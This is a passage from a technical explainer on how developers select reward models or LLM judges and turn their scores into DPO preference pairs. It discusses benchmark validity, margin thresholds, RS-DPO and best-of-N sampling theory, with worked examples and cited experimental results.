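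Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy separately from training results, using the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct answer. When gpt-oss-20b was the judge, its ratings were less accurate than its true/false judgments in all four settings, yet the ratings generally trained better policies. The weaker judge's ratings were more accurate than its true/false judgments in three of four settings, but they produced the better policy in only 3 of 8 training comparisons.

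Ties are a likely explanation. If six of eight responses score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied, and GRPO learns nothing from the differences between the responses in those pairs. When all eight scores are equal, it learns nothing from the prompt. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in every setting and were also more stable when the same judge assessed the same response again.

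Some of this should carry over to DPO, where ties also reduce the number of usable pairs. But GRPO uses the size of each score, so a small rating error has a small effect. In DPO, if the rater scores two equally good answers a tenth of a point apart, the resulting label counts as much as any other. Finer-grained ratings therefore help DPO only if the extra detail reflects real differences in quality.

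Having the judge give its verdict before its written critique produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then give a verdict to match. Zhou and colleagues, however, found that reasoning first helped their 8-billion-parameter judge, so developers should test both orders on their own judge.

### What static accuracy measures

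Static accuracy is the share of comparisons in a fixed test set that the rater orders correctly. For a test with $M$ pairs, it is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i, y_{w,i}) > r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the better response scores higher and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 50%. RewardBench 2 makes the task harder by setting one correct response against three incorrect ones in most of its categories, which brings guessing down to 25%. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions from real users. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

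RMB tests raters on pairs of responses and on best-of-N lists, where a rater passes only if it puts the one good response above every worse one. GPT-4o ordered 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs correctly but passed only 63.9% of the lists. If its mistakes were independent, 81.5% accuracy per comparison would give a pass rate of 66% with two worse responses and 54% with three. Picking the best response from a set is therefore much harder than ordering a pair.

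RewardBench 2 and RMB both measure accuracy on responses that the policy in training didn't write. RewardBench 2 draws its responses from 20 models and RMB from 14. For RewardBench 2's factuality questions, Malik and colleagues told models to insert subtle mistakes into some of the answers, and found that reward models caught these more easily than mistakes made unprompted. A policy's own samples contain only unprompted mistakes, so a test built largely on planted ones will overstate a rater's accuracy on those samples.

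Testing a rater on responses from several models introduces another distortion. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight models to 977 prompts. The reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or that model's family, slightly higher than reward models built on other bases did. Zhou and colleagues left sets of mixed large-model responses out of their validation because reward models strongly favored one of the large models. When one policy writes every candidate, this kind of preference raises all the scores together, so most of it cancels out. A rater can therefore do worse on a mixed test because of a bias that would do little harm in training on a policy's own samples.

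An average score also hides differences between subjects, which matter to a developer who wants safety pairs. Among the ten best raters on RMB, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings had a correlation of −0.57, so raters that did well on one tended to do worse on the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 70.5% of the best-of-N lists for helpfulness, the highest share, but only 51.8% for harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues note that judges sometimes return a neutral answer on harmful material because of their own safety training.

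Finally, static accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, whether the rater confuses two nearly equal answers or ranks nonsense above a correct proof. It doesn't show whether the mistakes tend to favor one kind of answer, such as longer ones, or how far apart the scores are. Malik and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues (2025), who found that a reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores on the policy's responses both affect reinforcement learning. The spread should matter less for DPO, where stretching all the scores changes no pair unless the developer sets a minimum margin.

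### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open supervised fine-tuned model, and used each of 113 reward models to pick one. Across mathematics, coding, factual and general tasks, the average quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. The experiment involved no training.

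The correlation is less useful for choosing between two good reward models because the 113 models ranged from very poor to very good. Among four that the researchers also used for training, one with a benchmark score of 60.0 reached 53.6 in best-of-N selection, while one with a score of 68.7 reached only 52.4. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger models got so many of the 16 answers right that the picks revealed little about the reward model.

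RMB's results suggest that the format of a test matters too. Zhou and colleagues ranked reward models by having them pick the best of five responses, then compared that ranking with the models' rankings on three tests. RMB's best-of-N test generally predicted that ranking better than its pairwise test did, and the original RewardBench predicted it poorly. That makes sense, since the best-of-N test is nearly the same task as the one it predicts. But Zhou and colleagues didn't train any policies, so their results show only which test best predicts best-of-N selection.

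The relationship was much weaker for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO and averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1. Reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 raised that to roughly the same level, close to the 60.3 of a version trained with DPO. For example, the reward model that scored 60.0 on the benchmark produced a policy that scored 59.5 on the tasks, and the one that scored 68.7 produced a policy that scored 59.8.

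This held only for reward models that matched the policy. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model started from a different fine-tuned model than the policy did, or when its training prompts came from a different collection than the PPO prompts. The starting model had the stronger effect. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores didn't improve the policy at all, although they still did well in best-of-N selection. Loosening the KL penalty, which limits drift from the starting policy, didn't recover the lost performance.

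Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training, yet a reward model that started from the first counted as a mismatch for a policy that started from the second. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well but PPO results poorly. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work by Wen and colleagues (2024), who asked whether accuracy tracks later performance at all, and by Frick and colleagues (2024), who included RLHF training in their evaluation of reward models.

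One plausible reason for the difference is that best-of-N selection uses only responses from the unchanged policy. PPO keeps moving the policy towards whatever scores highly, and a mismatched reward model may be less reliable on the new kinds of response that result. A single round of DPO falls between the two, because the rater scores only the starting policy's samples but the policy then changes.

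*Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) provides direct evidence that a mismatched rater can still be useful for DPO. Lee, Lee and Chang sampled two responses per prompt from each of two policies, one Llama and one Mistral, and labeled them with ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. After DPO, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 7.5% to 11.9% for the Llama policy and from 8.3% to 13.0% for the Mistral policy, so the rater helped the Mistral policy at least as much. The experiment didn't include a Mistral-based rater, so it can't show whether a matching rater would have done better.

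Chen and colleagues provide a small test of which benchmark predicts DPO results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with labels from several raters, including their own. The first two columns below give each rater's accuracy on two benchmarks. The last column gives the trained policy's average win rate on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The average was 40.3 before training.

| Rater | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Policy after DPO |
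|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 67.7 | 42.2 |
| RubricRM | 82.7 | 70.0 | 47.1 |
| RightDiff-4B | 84.8 | 74.1 | 47.1 |
| RightDiff-8B | 86.1 | 76.1 | 48.7 |

The rater with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst policy of the four. RM-Bench, which tests whether a rater judges correctly despite differences in style, ranked the raters in the same order as the policies they produced. This suggests that resistance to superficial features matters more for DPO than accuracy on easy comparisons. But the table covers only four raters and one policy, and the developers of two of the raters ran the experiment. In the same comparison, training on labels from an LLM judge lowered the policy's score to 37.7, so a poorly chosen rater can leave a policy worse than it was without preference training.

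A reward model's benchmark score is also a poor guide to how well its training data will train a policy. Melikidze and colleagues built several sets of preference pairs from 30 models' responses, then used each set to train both a reward model and, with DPO, a policy. One set raised the policy's average score by 0.137, more than any other, but raised the reward model's RewardBench 2 score by only 0.100, the smallest gain. Another raised the reward model's score by 0.297 but the policy's by only 0.016.

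For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend applying a successful reward model's training recipe to the policy's own SFT model instead of downloading the reward model itself. This can lower the benchmark score. With the same combined training data, a reward model based on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 68.2 and one based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8, yet the Tulu-based one was the better choice for training a Tulu policy. For DPO, the evidence for matching the reward model to the policy is too weak to justify training a new one before testing existing ones.

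### A test on the policy's own samples

The most relevant test uses the responses that the rater will actually have to rank. It needs people, but only a few hundred pairs.

1. Choose 400 prompts at random from the training prompts. Sample candidates from the policy with the same number of samples, temperature and length limit as in training, and score them with each rater under consideration.
2. For each prompt, take two candidates at random. For a separate set of prompts, take the pair that the training procedure would build from the rater's scores.
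3. Have three people compare the responses in each pair without seeing the scores, in shuffled order, and record the majority choice. Let them mark a pair as equal.
4. Calculate how often the rater agrees with the majority, first overall, then by topic and by margin.
5. On a further sample of prompts, have people compare the rater's top-scoring candidate with a random one from the same set.

The random pairs allow a fair comparison of several raters because no rater selected them. The training pairs show how many labels in the finished dataset would be right. Agreement is usually higher on the training pairs because their score gaps are wider, but the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in a large set also include the ones the rater misjudges most badly.

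Suppose that a rater agrees with people on 75% of 400 pairs. The 95% interval is

$$0.75 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{400}} = 0.75 \pm 0.042$$

or about 71% to 79%. Halving the interval takes four times as many pairs. Splitting the 400 into eight topics leaves 50 in each, with an interval of ±12 points, which is enough to expose a rater that fails on a subject but not to rank two decent ones. Three opinions on each of 400 pairs make 1,200 comparisons, which would cost about $800 at the earlier estimate of $0.67 per human label.

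Raters typically agree with human annotators about 75% of the time. Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels for RMB against three annotators on a sample of 200 pairs and found 75.4% agreement for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. Each figure is based on at most 200 pairs, so its margin of error is about ±6 points or wider. The reward model that Liu and colleagues used for statistical rejection sampling agreed with people slightly less often.

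These figures partly reflect disagreement among people. If each human label is right 85% of the time and the rater's mistakes are independent of the labeler's, a perfect rater would agree with the labels only 85% of the time. A rater with 75% agreement would be right about 86% of the time. The majority of three such labelers is right 94% of the time, which is the main reason to pay for three. The developer should also measure how often one labeler agrees with the others, since a rater that agrees with them as often is about as reliable as a single person.

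Only the pairs on which two raters disagree help show which is better. Suppose one rater agrees with people on 75% of the 400 pairs and the other on 78%, and they disagree with each other on 60. The second must then agree with people on 36 of those 60 and the first on 24. Two equally good raters would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so a three-point lead isn't a reason to pay for a more expensive rater.

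People should agree with the rater more often as the margin between the two scores grows. For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, a lead of two points implies that the higher-scoring response wins 88% of comparisons. If people agree with it only 70% of the time at that margin, the scores exaggerate the differences. If agreement doesn't rise with the margin at all, requiring a minimum margin will discard data without making the labels more reliable. An LLM judge's scores don't imply specific probabilities, but agreement should still be higher for a 9 against a 4 than for a 7 against a 6.

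In the comparison of top-scoring and random candidates, a useless rater's picks would win half the time. If there is an answer key, the developer can skip the human labels. Suppose the policy answers 40% of problems correctly on average, and 87% of its sets of four responses contain at least one correct answer. A rater whose top picks are correct 64% of the time has captured about half of the possible improvement from 40% to 87%. Since DPO also uses the rejected response, the developer should check the lowest-scoring candidates in the same way and count how many are correct. Neither RewardBench 2 nor RMB's best-of-N test measures how well a rater finds the worst response in a set.

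If two raters still look equal, the developer can train a trial policy on pairs from each and compare the results. The trial can be small, since 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs gave better policies than 60,000 random ones in Melikidze and colleagues' DPO experiments. They also measured how much their results varied by chance and disregarded differences below 0.008 in the average benchmark score. A developer needs a similar threshold to choose between raters based on a trial.

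## Turning scores into pairs or lists

Once the rater has scored the candidates, the developer must decide which comparisons to train on. For example, a reward model might score eight sampled responses to one prompt 3.1, 2.4, 2.2, 1.9, 1.7, 1.4, 0.8 and −1.5. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.3. Most of the scores are close together, and the −1.5 alone accounts for two-thirds of the variance. The developer can make anywhere from one to 28 training pairs from these eight responses.

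### What each rule yields

Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gives one pair, 3.1 against −1.5, with a margin of 4.6, and leaves the other six responses unused. Pairing the highest with a random other response also gives one pair, with an average margin of 1.8. One time in seven, the rejected response will be the one that scored 2.4, which is probably a good answer. Taking every pair gives 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, of which 15 have a margin of at least 1.0.

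Under the Bradley-Terry model, the scores also imply how often a label will be wrong. A person would reverse the label 1% of the time at a margin of 4.6 and 45% of the time at a margin of 0.2. The last column below shows the average of this rate over the pairs that each rule produces.

| Rule | Pairs | Smallest margin | Labels a person would reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest | 1 | 4.6 | 1% |
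| Highest against random | 1 | 0.7 | 19% |
| Margin of at least 1.0 | 15 | 1.0 | 12% |
| All pairs | 28 | 0.2 | 24% |

These percentages are accurate only if the reward model's scores are well calibrated, which is least likely at the extremes, as a later section explains. Even so, they show the drawback of using every pair. DPO treats each label as certain, so the pair scored 2.4 and 2.2 counts as much at the start of training as the pair scored 3.1 and −1.5.

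Extra pairs from one prompt also add less than pairs from new prompts, because they reuse the same few responses. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) includes a small test of this on sonnet writing. DPO on 65 pairs from 65 prompts scored 0.28 points higher than supervised fine-tuning on a measure of text overlap, while DPO on 325 pairs from 65 prompts brought no improvement. The gains were very small in every arm, so this is only weak evidence.

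### Ranked lists

To form a ranked list, the developer sorts the responses by score. In the example, the list runs from the response scored 3.1 down to the one scored −1.5. It contains the same 28 comparisons as the full set of pairs, but a list loss, which the next section covers, processes them together.

A full list has the same weakness as the full set of pairs, most obviously between neighboring responses. The seven gaps between adjacent scores are 0.7, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 2.3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person comparing each response with the next one down would reverse the order of about 2.5 of the seven pairs on average.

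One remedy is to thin the list. Keeping only the responses that scored 3.1, 1.9, 0.8 and −1.5 leaves gaps of 1.2, 1.1 and 2.3, so all six pairs differ by more than 1.0. Another is to put near-equal responses in the same tier and leave their order open, if the loss accepts ties. Either way, it makes sense to store all eight responses with their scores, because sampling and rating take most of the compute, while rebuilding pairs under a different rule takes minutes.

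### Margin thresholds and RS-DPO

A minimum margin lets the number of pairs vary with the spread of the scores. In Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, the method samples 16 responses per prompt, considers all 120 pairs, and keeps a pair if

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\right) > \eta$$

where $r_i$ is the higher score, $\tau$ is a temperature applied to the scores and $\eta$ is the threshold. With $\tau = 1$, the left side is the Bradley-Terry probability that the higher-scoring response wins. Setting $\eta = 0.85$ therefore keeps the pairs that the reward model is more than 85% sure of. Solving for the margin gives

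$$r_i - r_j > \tau \ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

which is 1.39 for $\eta = 0.80$, 1.73 for $0.85$ and 2.20 for $0.90$. In the example, a threshold of 0.85 keeps eight pairs. Seven of them pair the −1.5 with each of the other responses, and the eighth is the 3.1 against the 0.8.

That is a lopsided set. Since every pair has the same weight when DPO training begins, the initial push on each response is proportional to the number of pairs in which it is chosen minus the number in which it is rejected:

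| Rule | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +7 | +5 | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 |
| Margin of at least 1.0 | +5 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −7 |
| RS-DPO, $\eta = 0.85$ | +2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −7 |

Using all pairs pushes each response up or down according to its rank. RS-DPO's rule mostly pushes down the one outlier, and it pushes up the below-average response that scored 1.4 as strongly as the one that scored 2.4. A cap on how many pairs one response can appear in would prevent this, but Khaki and colleagues don't describe one.

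They tested their rule with a Llama-2-7B policy and two sets of prompts. The results below are for 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 graded both MT-Bench, which gives a score out of ten, and AlpacaEval, which gives a win rate against an older OpenAI model, with a standard error of 2.3 to 2.8 points.

| Rule | Pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | None | 5.12 | 60.2 |
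| Highest against random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0 |
| Highest against lowest | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5 |
| $\eta = 0.90$ | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8 |
| $\eta = 0.85$ | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2 |
| $\eta = 0.80$ | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7 |

The threshold rule did best, but part of its advantage came from having more pairs. When Khaki and colleagues reduced the $\eta = 0.90$ set to 10,300 pairs, its MT-Bench score fell to 5.37, compared with 5.34 for pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest. The best threshold is also unclear, because with the same reward model, lowering it from 0.85 to 0.80 raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 5.5 points on this set of prompts but reduced it by 7.4 points on the other.

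Their temperature experiment shows how noisy these comparisons are. A temperature of 0.8 with $\eta = 0.85$ requires a margin of 1.39, the same as a temperature of 1 with $\eta = 0.80$. The two settings produced 63,796 and 63,938 pairs, so the datasets must have been nearly identical if both came from the same scored responses. Yet the trained policies won 77.3% and 79.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons. A two-point difference between pairing rules is therefore weak evidence that one is better in this setup.

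The number of pairs a fixed threshold keeps also depends on the reward model's scale. On the second set of prompts, $\eta = 0.85$ kept 33,755 pairs with one reward model and 11,458 with another that was trained on less data and gave scores that were less spread out. A developer who changes reward models should reset the threshold, for example by choosing one that keeps the same number of pairs.

The argument for a minimum margin is that pairs with wider margins tend to have clearer preferences. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, had GPT-4 judge each of 512 pairs 12 times. Its verdicts were more consistent for pairs with wider reward-model margins. For the 20% of pairs with the widest margins, GPT-4 agreed with the original human labels 83% of the time. However, the reward model had trained on the human-labeled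 dataset these pairs came from, so its margins may be more reliable there than on a policy's new samples.

The exact minimum score margin for a pair does not seem to matter much in training. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) raised the minimum from 1 to 5 on their LLM judge's scale. This cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815 but changed the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by at most 2.4 points. A small set of clear comparisons did about as well as a set about 80 times larger. These were single runs, and the candidates included responses from a stronger teacher model, which probably made wide margins easier to find.

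The score gap also doesn't show whether the policy still has anything to learn from a pair. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes multiplying the gap by an estimate of the policy's remaining error on the pair and keeping the pair with the largest product.

### How low the rejected response should score

The lowest-scoring response in a handful of samples is usually a poor answer, but in hundreds of samples it can be something the policy almost never writes. *Finding the Sweet Spot* tested how this affects DPO. The four policies tested were Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 after supervised fine-tuning, and the ready-made instruct versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The researchers sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt, scored them with ArmoRM, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

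More samples didn't reliably help any of the four models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the largest decline. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.8% before DPO to 45.2% with 5 samples and 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The training loss kept falling as the number of samples grew, so the policy was getting better at separating the pairs while its answers got worse.

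To find out which end of the distribution was responsible, the researchers sampled 200 responses per prompt and selected seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that prompt's scores. They trained each of the four policies on each of the 21 possible pairings, for a total of 84 runs. Pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu - 2\sigma$ did best in most cases. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the highest and lowest of five samples and 5 points higher than pairing the highest and lowest of all 200.

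A follow-up on the same model with 400 samples shows how the rejected response's position affects the result when the chosen response is always the highest-scoring one.

| Position of the rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0% |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1% |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3% |
| $\mu$ | 48.2% |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3% |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4% |

Rejected responses scoring anywhere from the average down to two standard deviations below it worked almost equally well, although the paper calls the lower end, $\mu - 2\sigma$, crucial. The differences within that range are under a point, too small to mean much on 805 test prompts. Results were worse when the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one or was the worst of 400.

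This also helps explain why the usual rule, which pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest, worked best at around 20 samples. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 5 averages 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 20 averages 1.9 below, and the lowest of 400 about 3 below. With 20 samples, the rule already picks a rejected response close to $\mu - 2\sigma$.

The paper attributes the decline to the loss term $\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, which it says saturates when the score gap is very wide, so that the policy no longer learns from the pair. This doesn't quite work, because the rewards in the DPO loss are the policy's own implicit rewards, which start at zero for every pair, however far apart the reward model's scores are. A more likely explanation is that the lowest-scoring of several hundred responses tends to be broken in some obvious way, such as repeating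 itself or switching language. The policy can then lower the loss by avoiding a fault it rarely had. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that unclear prompts produce more trivial failures and so less informative pairs.

In practice, *Finding the Sweet Spot* uses the highest-scoring of all N responses as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of five random ones as the rejected response. Raising N then improves the chosen response without pushing the rejected one further into the low-scoring tail. The paper describes the lowest of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but under a normal distribution it is closer to $\mu - \sigma$, which did nearly as well as $\mu - 2\sigma$. With this method, performance rose steadily from 5 to 200 samples on all four models, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200.

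The gain requires many samples, and it may be smaller than it looks. The paper quotes an earlier result from another team, who trained the same Llama model with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring of five samples and reached 48.2%. That is 3 points above the paper's own result with the same recipe, and less than a point below its best 400-sample result with the highest-scoring response as chosen, so differences in how the two teams ran the training mattered about as much as the pairing rule.

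For the eight-response example, $\mu - 2\sigma$ is −1.1, and the closest response is the −1.5, so the rule picks the same pair as highest against lowest. The outlier itself lowers the target. Without it, the other seven scores have a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.7, so $\mu - 2\sigma$ is about 0.6 and the closest response is the 0.8. Rejecting the lowest of five random responses would pick the −1.5 in 62.5% of draws, the 0.8 in 27%, and the 1.4 or the 1.7 in the rest. With so few samples, it's more useful to read some of the lowest-scoring responses. If they are mostly cut off or garbled, the second-lowest is the better one to reject.

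### What a learner recovers from best-of-N pairs

The rules above differ in how much they use the size of the scores. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest uses only the order of the scores, so the pair would be the same if the −1.5 had been −150. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns from such data.

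The mathematics is simplest if the rejected response is a fresh, independent sample from the policy. Let $F$ be a response's quantile, meaning the share of the policy's responses that score below it. For a response at quantile $F$ to be the best of N, the other $N-1$ samples must all score lower, which has probability $F^{N-1}$. Any of the N samples could be the best one, so the chosen response follows the distribution

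$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = N F(y)^{N-1}\, \pi(y \mid x)$$

The rejected response follows $\pi$ itself. Now take two responses, $a$ and $b$, that appear together in a pair. The data contain "$a$ chosen, $b$ rejected" in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi(b)$, and the reverse in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi(a)$. The share of these pairs in which $a$ is chosen is

$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi(b) + \pi_w(b)\,\pi(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi(b)}\right)$$

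This is exactly the Bradley-Terry form, so the learner recovers the reward

$$\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi(y)} = \log\!\big(N F(y)^{N-1}\big) = (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}$$

Only each response's rank among the policy's responses remains; the original scores are lost. The weight $N F^{N-1}$ is how much more often a response appears as chosen than as an ordinary sample. With $N = 5$, a response at the 90th percentile has $(0.9/0.5)^4 \approx 10.5$ times the weight of the median one. The ratio is only 1.8 with $N = 2$ and about 6,700 with $N = 16$. In every case, the learned order matches the true order, provided the rater is right about which response is best.

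Margin thresholds bring back some of the lost information by dropping prompts on which all the responses are nearly equal.

DPO has a matching result. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

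If the reference policy supplies all the samples, substituting the best-of-N weight gives $\pi_{\text{DPO}} \propto F^{(N-1)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$. When $\beta = 1$, this is the distribution of best-of-N responses, so the trained policy would produce in one attempt what previously took N attempts and a rater. A smaller $\beta$ raises the exponent. With $N = 5$, the optimum matches the best of 9 samples at $\beta = 0.5$ and the best of 41 at $\beta = 0.1$. Real training stops well short of the exact optimum, but the formula shows that raising N and lowering $\beta$ have partly the same effect, so doing both compounds the policy's reliance on the rater's ranking.

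In practice, the rejected response comes from the same candidate set as the chosen one, so the chosen response always has the higher score. The loss then has no finite optimum, the same problem that DPO has with a frozen rater's labels. If the rejected response were instead sampled independently, it would outscore the best of five candidates one time in six, and the pairs that contradict the rater's order would keep the learned rewards finite. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the model class limits how large rewards can get, the result approaches that of the independent case as N grows.

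### Large or small N

Increasing N widens the learned margin between any two responses roughly in proportion to N. Estimation errors are less likely to reverse a wide margin, so the model needs fewer pairs to learn the correct order. But a larger N concentrates the data on a few kinds of comparison. If the rule pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest, both come from the middle half of the policy's range only if all N samples do, which happens with probability $(1/2)^N$. That is 25% of pairs with $N = 2$, 3% with $N = 5$, and one in 65,536 with $N = 16$. The model then has to infer the order of ordinary answers from comparisons between excellent and terrible ones.

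Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce. When labels are cheap, they recommend a small $N$ and using the saved generation to make more pairs. They tested this on reward models. On synthetic data, larger values of $N$ did better on small datasets, but with 131,072 pairs, $N = 2$ was up to 10 points more accurate than $N = 8$. On real responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger $N$ again helped when there were few pairs, but with more pairs a small $N$ only matched it. Training on 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$, but required twice as many responses.

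The advice for scarce labels depends on how much work each label takes. An annotator needs $N - 1$ comparisons to find the best of N responses, or 15 for 16 responses. The paper estimates about $\log_2 N$, which is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, not the number of comparisons. If people make the comparisons, a large N uses up much of the effort it was supposed to save.

With a frozen automatic rater, generating responses takes more compute than labeling them, so the theory favors a small N and more prompts. However, the paper's experiments tested only reward models, so the effect on policies remains open. *Finding the Sweet Spot* suggests that $N = 2$ is too small for DPO, at least with a fixed set of prompts. Going from two samples to five raised the win rate of all four policies, by 13 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by 1 to 9 points for the others. Five samples take two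 and a half times as much generation as two, and the researchers didn't test using the extra generation on more prompts instead. A developer with plenty of unused prompts should try that before increasing N beyond about 5 to 20.

Another way to improve the data is to change which responses the policy produces. The learned margin between two responses grows with the share of samples that score between them. Safety training must teach a model to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, and Pukdee and colleagues expected flawed but harmless answers to help by scoring between the two. Their reward models became more accurate when the data contained more responses from around the 15th percentile of scores, and less accurate when it contained more from around the 85th. A developer who filters out all weak candidates before pairing could lose these useful intermediate responses.

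### Chosen quality against rejected quality

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response matters much more than that of the rejected one. They sorted responses to UltraFeedback prompts into five tiers by reward-model score, varied one side of the pair at a time, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO. When the rejected response always came from the worst tier, moving the chosen response from the low tier to the best raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response always came from the best tier, moving the rejected response from the worst tier to the high tier lowered the win rate only to 33.6%. The model scored 12.7% before DPO.

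Improving the chosen response usually also widens its margin over the rejected one, so the two effects were tested separately. Widening the margin with the same chosen responses added 0.8 to 1.4 points, while improving the chosen responses at about the same margin added 7 to 9 points. These results suggest that a wide margin is mostly a sign that the chosen response is good.

The formula for the DPO optimum suggests why making a bad rejected response even worse changes little. Two sets of rejected responses that differ only where the chosen distribution has little probability give nearly the same ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ wherever it matters. As support, Pan and colleagues cite Khaki and colleagues' comparison of highest-against-lowest with highest-against-random pairs, which they describe as performing similarly. The results were similar on AlpacaEval, but on MT-Bench the model trained on random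 pairs scored 5.07, lower than the model before DPO, while the one trained on highest-against-lowest pairs scored 5.34.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also finds that more frequent high-quality responses strengthen the training signal. It shares two of its four authors with Pan and colleagues' paper, so it isn't fully independent support. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) addresses DPO's tendency, described earlier, to lower the probability of rejected responses without raising that of chosen ones. Its claim that rejected responses dominate the DPO loss is compatible with these findings, because rejected responses can drive the updates even if their exact quality has little effect on the final policy.

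The results from *Finding the Sweet Spot* fit this picture over most of the range. Moving the rejected response anywhere between $\mu$ and $\mu - 2\sigma$ changed the win rate by less than a point. The results do not fit at the ends, where using the lowest of 400 samples as the rejected response lowered the win rate by 7 points and using one at $\mu + 2\sigma$ lowered it by more than 20. Pan and colleagues worked with five responses per prompt, mostly from other models, so their worst tier was never as extreme as the worst of several hundred samples. Their theoretical argument is also weaker for a policy's own samples, because chosen and rejected responses then come from the same model and overlap heavily. This overlap makes it less likely that rejected responses differ only where the chosen ones are rare.

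Tsai and colleagues found that removing the teacher model's responses from the candidates lowered the trained policy's win rate by several points, as one would expect if good chosen responses matter most. But performance also dropped when they kept only the pairs in which the teacher's response won. The pairs in which the policy's own response beat the teacher's were evidently useful too, although a policy that only needed good examples to copy could have been trained without them.

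In the eight-response example, this evidence suggests keeping the response that scored 3.1 as the chosen one, and that it matters little whether the rejected one scored 1.4 or 0.8. Sampling a response better than the current best would help more than widening the margin between chosen and rejected by picking a worse rejected response.

### Ties and length filters

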